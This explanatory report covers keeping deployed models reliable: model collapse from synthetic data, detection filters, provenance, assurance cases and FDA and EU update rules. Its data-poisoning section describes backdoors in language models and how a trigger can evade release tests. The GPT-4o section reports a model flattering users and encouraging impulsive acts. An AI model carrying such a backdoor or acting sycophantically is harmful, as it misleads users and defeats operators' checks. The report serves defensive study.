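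The squared error of the mean falls much more slowly when most of each batch is synthetic. If less than half is synthetic, doubling the pool roughly halves the error, just as with purely real data. At 75% synthetic, halving the error requires a pool four times as large. At 90% the pool must be 32 times as large, and at 99% about $10^{15}$ times, which is more than anyone could collect. In the simulation at 90%, the error rose by 25% before it began to fall. Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator on mixed batches. Quality improved for every synthetic share below 100%, but at high shares the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory does not predict.

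Results are less favourable when developers don't keep the old batches. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) studied diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. They trained each generation on a mix of fresh real data and the previous generation's output. With 10% fresh data, the output on an artificial dataset kept spreading out over 20 generations. With 50% it degraded moderately, and with 90% it stayed stable. Collapse can therefore make output spread out, rather than narrow as it does for the bell curve.

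In their analysis, using a share $\alpha$ of fresh data in each generation multiplies an error made $m$ generations ago by $(1-\alpha)^{2m}$. After five generations, about 35% of the error remains if $\alpha$ is 10%, and 0.1% remains if $\alpha$ is 50%. If every generation adds the same new error, the total settles at roughly 5.3 times that error with 10% fresh data and 1.3 times with 50%. These figures hold only up to constant factors and when each generation's error is small.

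More pessimistic theoretical work by Dohmatob and colleagues describes lasting degradation even when a constant fraction of the data is real. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, cite it as a case of "strong" collapse. It need not contradict Turgeman and Tirer, because much depends on whether the source of the synthetic data improves. If a tenth of all the data keeps coming from one old model whose mean is wrong by 10 units, the pooled mean will be wrong by one unit however much data the developer collects. In Turgeman and Tirer's loop, the model generating the data improves as the pool does, so its errors shrink.

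The models may also belong to different companies. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) treats them as a network in which some models train on others' output. Errors stay under control if every model is connected to a reliable source of data, even through several other models. But a model with access to a reliable source can still collapse. In the paper's example, a model that trains only on its own output collapses, and so does a second model that trains on both that output and a stable source. A company that buys synthetic data therefore has reason to ask what its supplier's model was trained on.

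### Different meanings of collapse

Much of the disagreement over whether collapse is inevitable comes from differing definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some researchers count any increase in error over training on real data alone as collapse. Others require the increase to be catastrophic or to continue without limit. Still others define collapse as variety falling to zero, rare cases vanishing, or a model starting to produce things that never occur in the real data.

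Researchers agree on the measurements from one experiment on face images but disagree about whether they show collapse. The error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues, who ran the experiment, called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same result as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

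Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic scenarios depend on unrealistic conditions, mainly the deletion of all earlier data, and that the loss of rare cases deserves more attention. The group isn't neutral in this dispute, because Schaeffer and Koyejo also worked on the accumulation experiments, but its point about deletion is a good one. Meta trained the first version of its Llama language model on 1.4 trillion tokens and the third on 15 trillion, and developers don't expand a dataset that much by discarding the old one.

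An operator cannot use any of the eight definitions of collapse to judge whether a system is still good enough. Some researchers would not say a model had collapsed if its error doubled and then stayed there, but that error could easily put a medical model below its required performance.

### What this means for a deployed system

Most of the models discussed so far are outside this loop. When a hospital refits a sepsis model every year on diagnoses confirmed by doctors, each refit adds new information from real patients. Treatment may have altered some outcomes, but the model did not generate the data. A detector trained on its own predictions is closer to the loop.

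The number of rounds also differs, since a yearly retraining schedule gives five generations in five years. In the bell-curve example, the expected variance after five generations would still be 95% of the original with 100 values per round, and 99.95% with 10,000. Sampling error alone is therefore unlikely to ruin a system that trains on a large dataset a few times. A systematic error in the generated data is more worrying because a larger dataset won't reduce it.

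Take the software that drafts consultation notes, with invented figures. Doctors writing by hand mention a certain drug reaction in 10 of every 10,000 notes, and the software mentions it half as often as its training notes do. The hospital uses the software for 60% of notes and retrains it each year on that year's notes. If $q_t$ is the number of mentions per 10,000 notes in year $t$, then

$$q_{t+1}=0.4\times10+0.6\times0.5\,q_t=4+0.3\,q_t.$$

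The number of mentions falls from 10 to 7, then to 6.1, and settles at about 5.7. The doctors' own notes stop the decline, but only after more than four in ten mentions are lost. If the software wrote every note, the number would halve each year. Any other model that uses these notes to detect the reaction would have poorer data, even if it was never trained on its own output.

Accumulation is harder to apply in a hospital or a security company than in the experiments, which assume that the true distribution never changes. In use it does change, so the old records that guard against synthetic data may be out of date. Clinical notes from 2015, for example, contain no machine-written text, but they describe the treatments and coding rules of that year. New, independently verified cases help with both problems, so they are more useful than old real data or new synthetic data.

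### Detecting machine-generated data

An operator could try to filter out machine-generated records before retraining. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, even perfect filtering brings only a limited benefit if less than half of each new batch is synthetic. With 90% to 95% synthetic data and a pool of a million values, it would increase the effective sample size, measured in independent real values, about 1,000-fold. Turgeman and Tirer also note that reliably detecting synthetic data remains an open problem.

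Language models tend to choose probable words, so many detectors of machine-generated text score a document with another language model and flag it if the text is unusually predictable. Ordinary legal, clinical and computer-code documents can also be very predictable, so a filter that uses these detectors may remove the specialist material an operator needs.

*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi et al., 2026) scores a collection of documents as a whole instead of judging each one. It measures the variety of words, the frequency of rare phrases, and how much the text's predictability varies across three small language models. It then compares these measurements with those from a sample of text written before generative models were common. The scores ranked collections by how much synthetic text they contained, even when the text came from generator families that the researchers had held out.

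A simple threshold raised about four times as many false alarms as intended, but a better calibration procedure brought the rate close to its target. The study doesn't establish that filtering helps, because the synthetic text hadn't reduced accuracy in its small fine-tuning test. Removing more text than was synthetic also risked doing harm. The study is small, covers only English, and assumes that nobody is trying to evade detection.

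A detector that catches most synthetic documents can still remove many useful human ones. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 documents are synthetic, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the human documents. Filtering then removes 900 synthetic documents and 450 human ones. The synthetic share drops from 10% to about 1.2%, but a third of the removed documents were written by people. If most of those 450 were clinical notes about rare conditions, the filter would cause the loss of rare cases that it was meant to prevent.

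Developers can also filter out machine-generated data by detecting watermarks, which are statistical patterns that a generator hides in its output. Xie and Hu (2026) list watermarking among the existing defences in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*. It can work only if the generator's maker added a watermark and nobody has edited the text enough to destroy it.

Operators can also monitor the model's output for a loss of variety. SIGMA, a method from Gu and colleagues, turns each output sentence into a list of numbers and in effect measures the volume these lists span. If a model gives nearly the same answer to every question, the volume is close to zero. The method needs only the outputs, so a company can use it on a model it can't inspect internally. Its precision depends mainly on how many outputs the company samples, and halving the margin of error requires four times as many.

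Such a measure should use the same set of questions every time, because a narrower range of questions would also produce a narrower range of answers. It doesn't show whether the answers are correct, and it may barely change when one rare disease disappears from a large vocabulary. Xie and Hu recommend also tracking performance on rare names and subjects, since it tends to worsen early.

### Data poisoning

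Training data can also be contaminated on purpose. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training data to make the model worse in general or to cause one particular mistake. A backdoor is a hidden fault that causes such a mistake only when the input contains a certain trigger. Xie and Hu mention an image classifier that an attacker could cause to read a stop sign as a speed limit. Unlike model collapse, poisoning needs no repeated loop and affects classifiers as well as generative models.

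An attacker may need to alter very little training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data. If this holds more widely, adding clean data is a poor defence, and knowing that less than 0.1% of a dataset is suspicious offers little reassurance. The main experiments tested a simple backdoor that made the models produce gibberish. More complicated behaviour may need more documents, and an attacker still has to get them into the dataset.

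Each retraining gives an attacker another chance to insert tampered data. Suppose, for illustration, that each new batch has a 2% chance of containing tampered data that the operator's checks miss. Over three years, a model retrained annually has about a 6% chance of being trained on such a batch, and a model retrained monthly has a 52% chance ($1-0.98^{36}$). This calculation assumes the risks are independent, which they aren't, since an attacker who gets in once will probably try the same route again. But frequent updates still add a risk that a calculation based on staleness alone leaves out. Malware detectors are particularly exposed, because they need frequent updates and the people they are meant to stop write many of the programs in their training data.

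Accumulating data, which protects against model collapse, makes poisoning last longer. If an operator keeps every batch, any altered records stay in the training set of each later version until somebody finds them.

Reading the data may not reveal a problem. Xie and Hu describe experiments in which a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generated data that had nothing to do with owls. A "student" model trained on the data acquired the preference, even after the researchers had filtered the data. The preference spread only when both models had started from the same base model, as is common when a company retrains a product on its earlier output.

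### Provenance, clean tests and rollback

A provenance record lists where each item came from, when it arrived, who or what labeled it, and which model versions were trained on it. For a consultation note, it would include whether a doctor or a program wrote the first draft. Recording this takes little effort at the time, and nobody may be able to work it out five years later. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that companies share this information with one another, since no single developer can trace all the generated text on the web. They expect developers who collected web text before language models became popular to have an advantage.

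Provenance records can be wrong. A contractor paid to write examples by hand may use a chatbot without saying so, and an attacker will lie about the source. The records are therefore most useful for limiting the damage. If one supplier's data turn out to have been tampered with, the operator can find all the affected batches and every model version trained on them.

A fixed test set lets the operator compare each new version of a model on the same cases. The operator builds it from verified cases, keeps it separate from the training data and restricts who can change it. It should include extra examples of rare cases, because an overall score can hide a failure in a small group. If the model's sensitivity for a rare type fell from 80% to 40%, a test set with 100 cases of that type would make the fall obvious.

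A fixed set also goes out of date, so the operator needs a second set of recent cases with independently checked outcomes. If performance falls on the recent set but holds on the fixed one, conditions in the world have probably changed. If it falls on the fixed set immediately after a retraining, the new data or the training process is a more likely cause. Developers should keep some test cases hidden until the final check.

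Before release, the operator can train one version with the newest batch and another without it, and compare them on both sets. This takes an extra training run but shows what the batch changed. Such tests are good at detecting a loss of quality but usually miss a backdoor, because the test cases almost certainly don't contain the trigger. Releasing the new version to a small share of users first limits the harm but can also miss a backdoor, since an attacker can wait until everyone has the new version before using the trigger.

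Rollback means returning to an earlier version when a release goes wrong. The operator has to keep the old model, its alert threshold, the software that prepares its inputs and a copy of its training data. Keeping only the model is a common mistake, because it may not run correctly on inputs prepared by newer software. The old version will also be more out of date than when it was last used, so the operator needs to check it on recent cases before putting it back into use.

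The previous version of a model isn't always safe to restore. If tampered data entered the training set in March and nobody noticed until September, a hospital that retrains monthly may have six bad versions in a row. Its provenance records should show that February's model predates the tampering, so the hospital can use that model while it retrains on data without the affected records. Retraining from the current model could preserve the fault, because removing records from a dataset doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them.

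## Keeping the evidence of safety valid after a change

After an update or a rollback, a hospital has to decide how much of its old safety evidence still applies. Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power organise such evidence in an assurance case, a written argument that a system will work as intended for a particular use and setting.

*Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) explains how people build an assurance case. They start with a claim about the system, divide it into smaller claims, and attach evidence to each, such as test results. They also write down the setting and the assumptions behind the argument. Many draw the case as a diagram using goal structuring notation, which was developed at the University of York in the 1990s. A regulator can follow any claim in the diagram down to its evidence and look for gaps.

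### A case for a heart-scan model

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model reads ultrasound scans to find patients whose hearts pump weakly. The hospital claims that in its cardiology clinic the model finds at least 85% of these patients, and that at least 40% of its alerts are correct. It has this evidence:

- In a test, the model found 276 of 300 patients with weak hearts (92%).
- It gave no alert for 630 of 700 other patients (90%).
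- Clinic records show that 10% of patients have a weak heart.
- A software log shows that the clinic runs the version it tested, and that no test patient was in the training data.

The argument connects this evidence to the claim. With 300 patients, allowing for chance, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 89% to 95%, which is still above 85%. Among 1,000 clinic patients, the model would give about 92 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so about half the alerts would be correct. The argument also depends on the clinic's patients and ultrasound machines being similar to those in the test.

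Suppose the clinic starts accepting patients directly from family doctors, and the share with weak hearts falls from 10% to 3%. Even if the model is as good as before, only about 22% of its alerts are now correct, so the second half of the claim is false. The 92% figure is also doubtful, because the new patients may have milder disease that is harder to see on a scan.

If the clinic buys new ultrasound machines instead, the share of patients with weak hearts stays the same, but both test results no longer apply because they come from the old machines' images. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for research on AI in heart imaging (Kagiyama, Tokodi and colleagues, 2025), warns that a model can learn irrelevant features such as the ultrasound machine's manufacturer. If most patients with weak hearts in the training data were scanned on one brand, the model may have learned to treat that brand as a sign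 of a weak heart. The checklist asks researchers to report each scanner's make, model and software version. A hospital that keeps the same records can tell which scans its evidence covers.

The clinic could scan some patients on both machines and compare the model's answers. Agreement for 98 of 100 patients with weak hearts would be encouraging but not quite enough. The true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 7%, and a 7-point fall from 92% would leave no margin above 85%.

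After retraining, the old test results no longer apply because they describe the previous version, but the test patients are still suitable, so the hospital can run the new version on the same 1,000 scans in an afternoon. It must first check that none of these scans has entered the training data. It also shouldn't test many versions on them and release whichever scores best. If 20 versions were equally good and made unrelated errors, the highest score would be about 3 points too high on average. Similar versions share many errors, so the excess would be smaller.

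| Evidence | Patients change | Scanner changes | Model retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with weak hearts | Expired | Valid | Valid |
| Detection and false-alert rates | Doubtful | Expired | Expired, but the hospital can reuse the test scans |
| Log of the version in use | Valid | Valid | Expired |
| Separation of test and training patients | Valid | Valid | Needs a new check |

Two of these changes don't alter the model, so a hospital that reviews its safety evidence only after a software update would miss them.

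### Updating the case from live data

An assurance case is usually a document, so it doesn't update itself when the clinic changes. Burr and Leslie describe tools that track the reports and logs behind a case and notify developers when one changes. Some tools can also alter the case automatically. In the heart-scan example, the hospital could tag each test result with the model version, scanner software and patient group it covers. If any of these changed, software would mark the result as expired, along with every claim that depended on it.

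Live data can also show when a safety claim may no longer hold. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (Al-Horani and Tadesse, 2026) proposes limits for hospitals, with a review if AUC falls by more than 5%, the calibration slope moves by more than 20%, or the Brier score rises by more than 15%. A yellow alert means investigate, orange means recalibrate, and red means return to an earlier version. A person assesses the clinical impact and the cause before the hospital acts.

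They also use the population stability index (PSI), which measures how far the mix of cases has moved. If group $i$ made up a share $e_i$ of patients at launch and makes up $a_i$ now, then

$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_i(a_i-e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}.$$

Al-Horani and Tadesse propose investigating when the index exceeds 0.1 and retraining when it exceeds 0.2. If patients aged 65 and over grew from 30% to 45% of the total, the index would be just under 0.1. If they grew to 60%, it would be 0.38, well above the threshold for retraining. Like any measure of the inputs alone, the index cannot show whether the model is making more mistakes.

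The limits on performance would have led to a review of the sepsis model that Kopanitsa followed, but not in its first six months, when its calibration slope fell by 13%. Later the slope was down 30% and the AUC about 6%, and either drop would have been enough. A hospital that relied on the model's sepsis probabilities might want a tighter limit on the slope. Al-Horani and Tadesse tell hospitals to adjust the limits to their own patients and tolerance for risk.

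Automatic updating can also put a misleading number into an assurance case. In the earlier cardiac arrest example, the model's measured precision halved because treatment worked. Software that copied the lower figure into the assurance case would mark the model as failing. Somebody still has to judge whether an automatically updated metric measures the right thing.

### Why methods for updating were scarce

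*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) surveyed ways of producing safety evidence at every stage from collecting data to using the model. Only two of the methods it listed for the deployment stage supported updating a model. Ashmore and colleagues suggested this was because few if any manufacturers then had large numbers of autonomous systems in use. Manufacturers with few systems to update would have had little reason to develop such methods.

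They did describe three ways of making the switch itself safe. A self-driving car can park with its doors locked and nobody inside while it installs the new version. A system that cannot stop can run two copies, update the spare while the other works, and then swap them. Some programming languages let engineers replace code while it runs. These techniques prevent failures during installation, but they provide no evidence that the new model works well.

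Ashmore and colleagues also left open how to manage updates across a fleet. A manufacturer can release a new version to a few sites first and measure its effects, but meanwhile the sites run different versions, and a good result for one doesn't establish that the other is safe. The problem matters more now that hundreds of hospitals can use the same product, as they do with Epic's second sepsis model. Al-Horani and Tadesse add that if hospitals each adapt a shared model to their own patients, the versions multiply and it becomes harder to establish who is responsible for each one.

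The clearest improvement since 2019 is a procedure that lets regulators approve updates in advance. Researchers have also compared updating strategies on real patient records, as Davis and colleagues did with the national kidney injury model. But there is still little evidence from working systems, as Naveed and colleagues found for monitoring tools.

### The American change control plan

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer generally has to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining a diagnostic model can easily be such a change. If each submission took months, an annual update could be out of date by the time it reached patients.

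A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get permission for a set of future changes when it first applies to sell the device, or when it applies to change one already on sale. FDA's explicit authority to accept these plans comes from a 2022 law, although the agency had allowed them for some time before that, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The current recommendations are in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued that August. A plan has three parts:

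- a description of each planned change;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing the changes;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

Under the 2024 version of FDA's guidance, the protocol should cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, and set the criteria for accepting a new version in advance. A plan can include manual changes and changes that software makes automatically, which the agency calls continuous learning. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer can use another approach that satisfies the law.

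For the heart-scan model, the manufacturer might plan to retrain every year on recent scans from the same kinds of clinic. It might promise to release a new version only if the lower end of the 95% interval for its detection rate is above 85%. A version that found 270 of 300 patients would pass, with an interval starting at about 87%. One that found 261 would fail even though its detection rate was 87%, because its interval would start at about 83%. The manufacturer would then have to keep the old version or try again.

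The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has since published similar principles. Its *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) recommends acceptance criteria that are quantitative, statistically sound and clinically meaningful. A plan should include a mechanism that prevents the release of any change that fails them. The changed software should also continue to meet the requirements for the version that regulators authorised, which protects against a series of small losses. If each new version only had to be within 2 percentage points of the one before it, a detection rate of 92% could fall to 84% in four updates, even though every update passed its test.

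### What falls outside a plan

A planned change must stay within the device's original intended use. IMDRF's example of an acceptable change is an update with newer data that covers more of an existing patient population. The heart-scan manufacturer could not use its plan to extend the device to a different disease or, if it was intended only for adults, to children. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that changes that depart from the authorised plan also require a new submission. IMDRF says that revising the plan will probably require fresh authorisation, although some countries may allow minor revisions without it. A manufacturer therefore can't lower the pass mark after a disappointing test and continue under the original authorisation.

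A company can seek clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a change control plan, the company must compare its device with the version that existed before any changes under that plan. FDA examined the evidence for that version, but the manufacturer released later versions based on its own tests.

Al-Horani and Tadesse object that plans suit predictable changes and struggle with real concept drift, which is often unpredictable. But a plan has to specify the repair, not the cause. Nobody writing a plan in 2018 would have listed a pandemic that changed the meaning of a fever, but a manufacturer with permission to retrain on recent patients could have done so during COVID-19, provided that it had enough confirmed sepsis cases and the new version passed its tests. If the repair required a new kind of input, such as a COVID-19 test, that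 permission would not have been enough.

A more serious limitation is that plans are optional, and a plan allows the manufacturer to retrain a model but doesn't require it to. The manufacturer also can't retrain promptly unless somebody notices that performance is falling. FDA may attach conditions to a plan, such as performance requirements or a duty to notify people if the device doesn't work as intended.

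FDA has authorised plans through all three of its main routes to market, according to Healthcare Dive. This shows that manufacturers of quite different devices can get a plan authorised, but not how many have done so or how often they have used the permission.

Some hospital software never goes through this process. In January 2026, the FDA said it would ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician (Mondaq, *Ringing In The New Year With Digital Health*, 2026). The legal exemption for decision-support software doesn't cover programs that analyse medical images, so the heart-scan model would still be a regulated device. For exempt software, the hospital may be the only organisation besides the vendor that checks the evidence.

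### Action on real-world performance in 2026

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Testing such a device on every possible question before launch is impractical, and its behaviour can change later. The agency is therefore considering whether to accept more uncertainty before launch and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). That monitoring might have to cover an underlying model that another company supplies and updates.

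The paper imposes no requirements. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that it isn't even draft guidance. The paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that FDA has also made AI guidance one of its priorities for fiscal year 2027.

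Monitoring often can't catch failures reliably when true outcomes are late or missing. Relying on it more in those cases would expose the people using the device to extra risk until the failures came to light.

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act requires monitoring of high-risk systems, which include most clinical applications, according to Al-Horani and Tadesse. Under Article 72, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The effort should be proportionate to the risk. By contrast, an American change control plan is optional for manufacturers.

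Under Article 15, if a high-risk system continues to learn after its release, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence future inputs. This plainly covers a model that updates itself after every case, but it is less clear whether it covers one that its developer retrains by hand once a year. The simulated intensive care models that learned from their own false predictions also got worse with yearly retraining, so a cautious provider would treat both kinds of model the same way.

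The Act also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. This is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This approach is similar to an American change control plan, and a manufacturer selling in both markets could probably use much of the same testing for each.

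A hospital that substantially modifies a system it bought can also take on a provider's duties. If it refitted a commercial sepsis model on its own patients' data, it might become legally responsible for both the model and the safety evidence. Recalibrating the model's probabilities seems less likely to have this effect, but the Act doesn't exempt recalibration, so the outcome would depend on what the change did.

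These duties do not yet apply to most high-risk systems. They were originally due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively.

### Locked or adaptive models

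A locked model gives the same output for the same input until someone releases a new version. This makes it easier to certify, but it can become outdated. An adaptive model changes as it learns from new cases, which may keep it accurate, but the version in use may differ from the tested version.

Supporters of locked models can point out that safety evidence takes time to collect. To show with 95% confidence that a dangerous error occurs in fewer than one case in 1,000, a hospital needs about 3,000 cases without one, since $0.999^{3000}$ is about 5%. At 1,000 cases a month, a locked model reaches that number in three months, while a model that changes every week never has more than about 250 cases on any one version. A locked model's errors are also easier to investigate, because engineers can rerun the same case and get the same result.

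Supporters of adaptive models can reply that consecutive versions are usually similar, so last week's cases are still partly relevant. This is reasonable for small adjustments, but it requires a limit on the model's total change, since many small steps in one direction can add up to a very different model. Supporters can also reply that the evidence for a locked model becomes outdated. Three thousand cases from before the clinic replaced its ultrasound machines are weak support for using the model afterwards, even though the model hasn't changed.

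The best argument for adaptive models is that fixed models can deteriorate before they are updated. Kopanitsa followed four hospital systems with fixed models, and all four had lost calibration within six months. In Dasari's simulations, continual learning also outperformed every policy for refitting an otherwise fixed model. If a regulator insists on a locked version because it is easier to assess, patients may get predictions that are wrong, even though they are well documented.

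However, Dasari's model received the correct answer immediately after each prediction, which few medical models do. An adaptive model can also learn from contaminated outcomes before anyone checks them, or forget rare conditions. Al-Horani and Tadesse cite forgetting as a major barrier to using continually learning models for medical imaging. A locked model may become less accurate as the world changes, but it can't learn new faults from new data.

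A hospital can get part of the benefit of both a locked model and one that keeps learning. A locked version gives the alerts while a copy learns in the background, and nobody sees the copy's predictions. Every three months the hospital freezes the copy, tests it on recent cases with independently checked outcomes, and releases it only if it passes. If the copy fails, the hospital keeps using the old version or withdraws it. The copy can still learn from outcomes that the locked model has influenced, so the hospital has to deal with this contamination before the test.

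This arrangement is the better default for medical models because most measured declines in performance took months or years, and a quarterly release could keep up with them. It would be too slow for a sudden change such as COVID-19, but a sepsis model that learned continuously would also have needed confirmed diagnoses from the new patients before it could adjust. Learning during use makes most sense when conditions change faster than people can test new versions and the true outcomes arrive faster than conditions change. The model that predicts low blood sugar an hour ahead could get outcomes quickly enough, but few other medical models could.

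## Systems built on a model that a supplier updates

An organisation can freeze a model and test each new version before release only if it controls the model. In many newer products, another company has that control. An app that drafts consultation notes, for example, may send each transcript to a general-purpose language model on a supplier's computers and receive the note back. The app's developer writes the instructions and pays for each request but never holds a copy of the model.

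The supplier of a hosted model can train it further, edit its system prompt (standing instructions that come before every conversation), replace the software and chips that run it, or tighten the safety filters that block certain requests. With tighter filters, a security company whose product uses the model to explain suspicious code might start getting refusals, even though the model is as capable as before. The supplier can also withdraw the model.

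### Fixed versions and moving names

Developers' software sends requests to a hosted model by name through an application programming interface (API). Some names refer to a fixed version. For example, gpt-5-2025-08-07 is the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI dated August 7, 2025. With other names, the supplier can change which version the name refers to. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), chat-latest points to the newest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, and the company updated it on June 24, 2026.

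A supplier can change a model without changing its name, even when the name sounds specific. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an update to GPT-5.5 Instant, in both ChatGPT and the API, that made its answers easier to read and less often too long or full of bullet points. A program that finds a patient's medicines by looking for bullet points might then miss some, even though most readers would welcome the change.

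People who use ChatGPT directly have even less control. In October 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6's answers shorter and less flattering on its free and cheapest plans but left the main GPT-6 model unchanged on two more expensive plans, according to *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) by Releasebot, which collects companies' announcements. Two people using "GPT-6" on the same day could therefore get different behaviour. In *Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, ShaggyBeats complained that a familiar setting had moved to another model without warning.

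### The 2023 ChatGPT study

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou drew wide attention to this problem in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. When they asked the model whether each of 500 numbers was prime, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. When they tried non-prime numbers, the March version still nearly always answered "prime", while the June version nearly always answered "not prime". On a test containing only primes, this change in the model's usual answer looked like a collapse in ability. Chen and colleagues later added non-prime numbers and reported a smaller fall in accuracy, from 84% to 51%.

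"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" also reported that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Critics replied, correctly, that the study had measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. But a product that ran the model's code automatically would still have failed. Those versions are now obsolete, so the results are useful mainly as a guide to testing. A customer should score format and correctness separately, and include test cases whose correct answers differ.

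### OpenAI's GPT-4o update in 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI adjusts its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also included newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

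The release reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night as a quick fix, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The release was fully withdrawn about five days after it first went out.

The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it measured approval, and the update had trained the model partly on approval. OpenAI now says it will test for sycophancy and let behavioural problems block a release even when the numbers are good.

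The supplier also hadn't announced the update in advance, because it expected the effects to be subtle. A business that noticed a change on Saturday would have had little evidence of whether the cause was its own software or the model.

### Faults in the software that runs Claude

A hosted model's answers can get worse without any change to the model itself. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that lowered the quality of answers from Claude, the company's family of language models, in August and September 2025.

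The first fault began on August 5, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to that model. A routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers later raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Conversations that reached the wrong servers tended to stay there, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. Anthropic began installing a fix on September 4 and finished on its own platform on September 16.

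The second fault, from August 25 to September 2, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or obvious errors into code. The third affected how Claude chose the next token. Claude calculates a probability for every possible token and picks among the most likely, and Anthropic was using a shortcut to find those quickly. A bug sometimes made the shortcut discard the most likely token. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this bug, and engineers removed the workaround in late August because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. They reversed the change for one model on September 4 and for another on September 12.

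Users began reporting problems in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation late that month. Its tests had missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and test scores vary by chance. The same request could fail once and then succeed. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

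### Claude Code in 2026

The most similar episode in 2026 concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the models.

| Change | In effect | Why testing did not prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | March 4 to April 7 | Tests showed a slight loss of quality, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
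| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | It appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments hid it |
| An instruction to write shorter answers | April 16 to April 20 | The tests before release showed no loss, but a broader set later showed a 3% drop |

User reports again led Anthropic to the problem, and the company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the bug. None of the three changes affected developers who called the models directly through the API, but the changes did affect those who used Anthropic's kit for building agents (programs in which a model carries out a task in many steps).

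These accounts are unusually detailed, but the companies wrote them about themselves, and outsiders can't check the figures. Anthropic says it doesn't normally share so much about its infrastructure. A supplier that has published no such report may therefore have had just as many faults.

### How long a model stays available

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model in the API and three months for specialised variants, but it may give only two weeks for previews. It reserves the right to give less notice for safety or legal reasons. The table combines OpenAI's schedule with dates from endoflife.date, an independent tracker.

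| Model in the API | Released | Notice given | Shutdown | Total availability | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | Aug 2024 | Oct 14, 2026 | Jan 14, 2027 | 29 months | 3 months |
| o4-mini | Apr 2025 | Apr 22, 2026 | Oct 23, 2026 | 18 months | 6 months |
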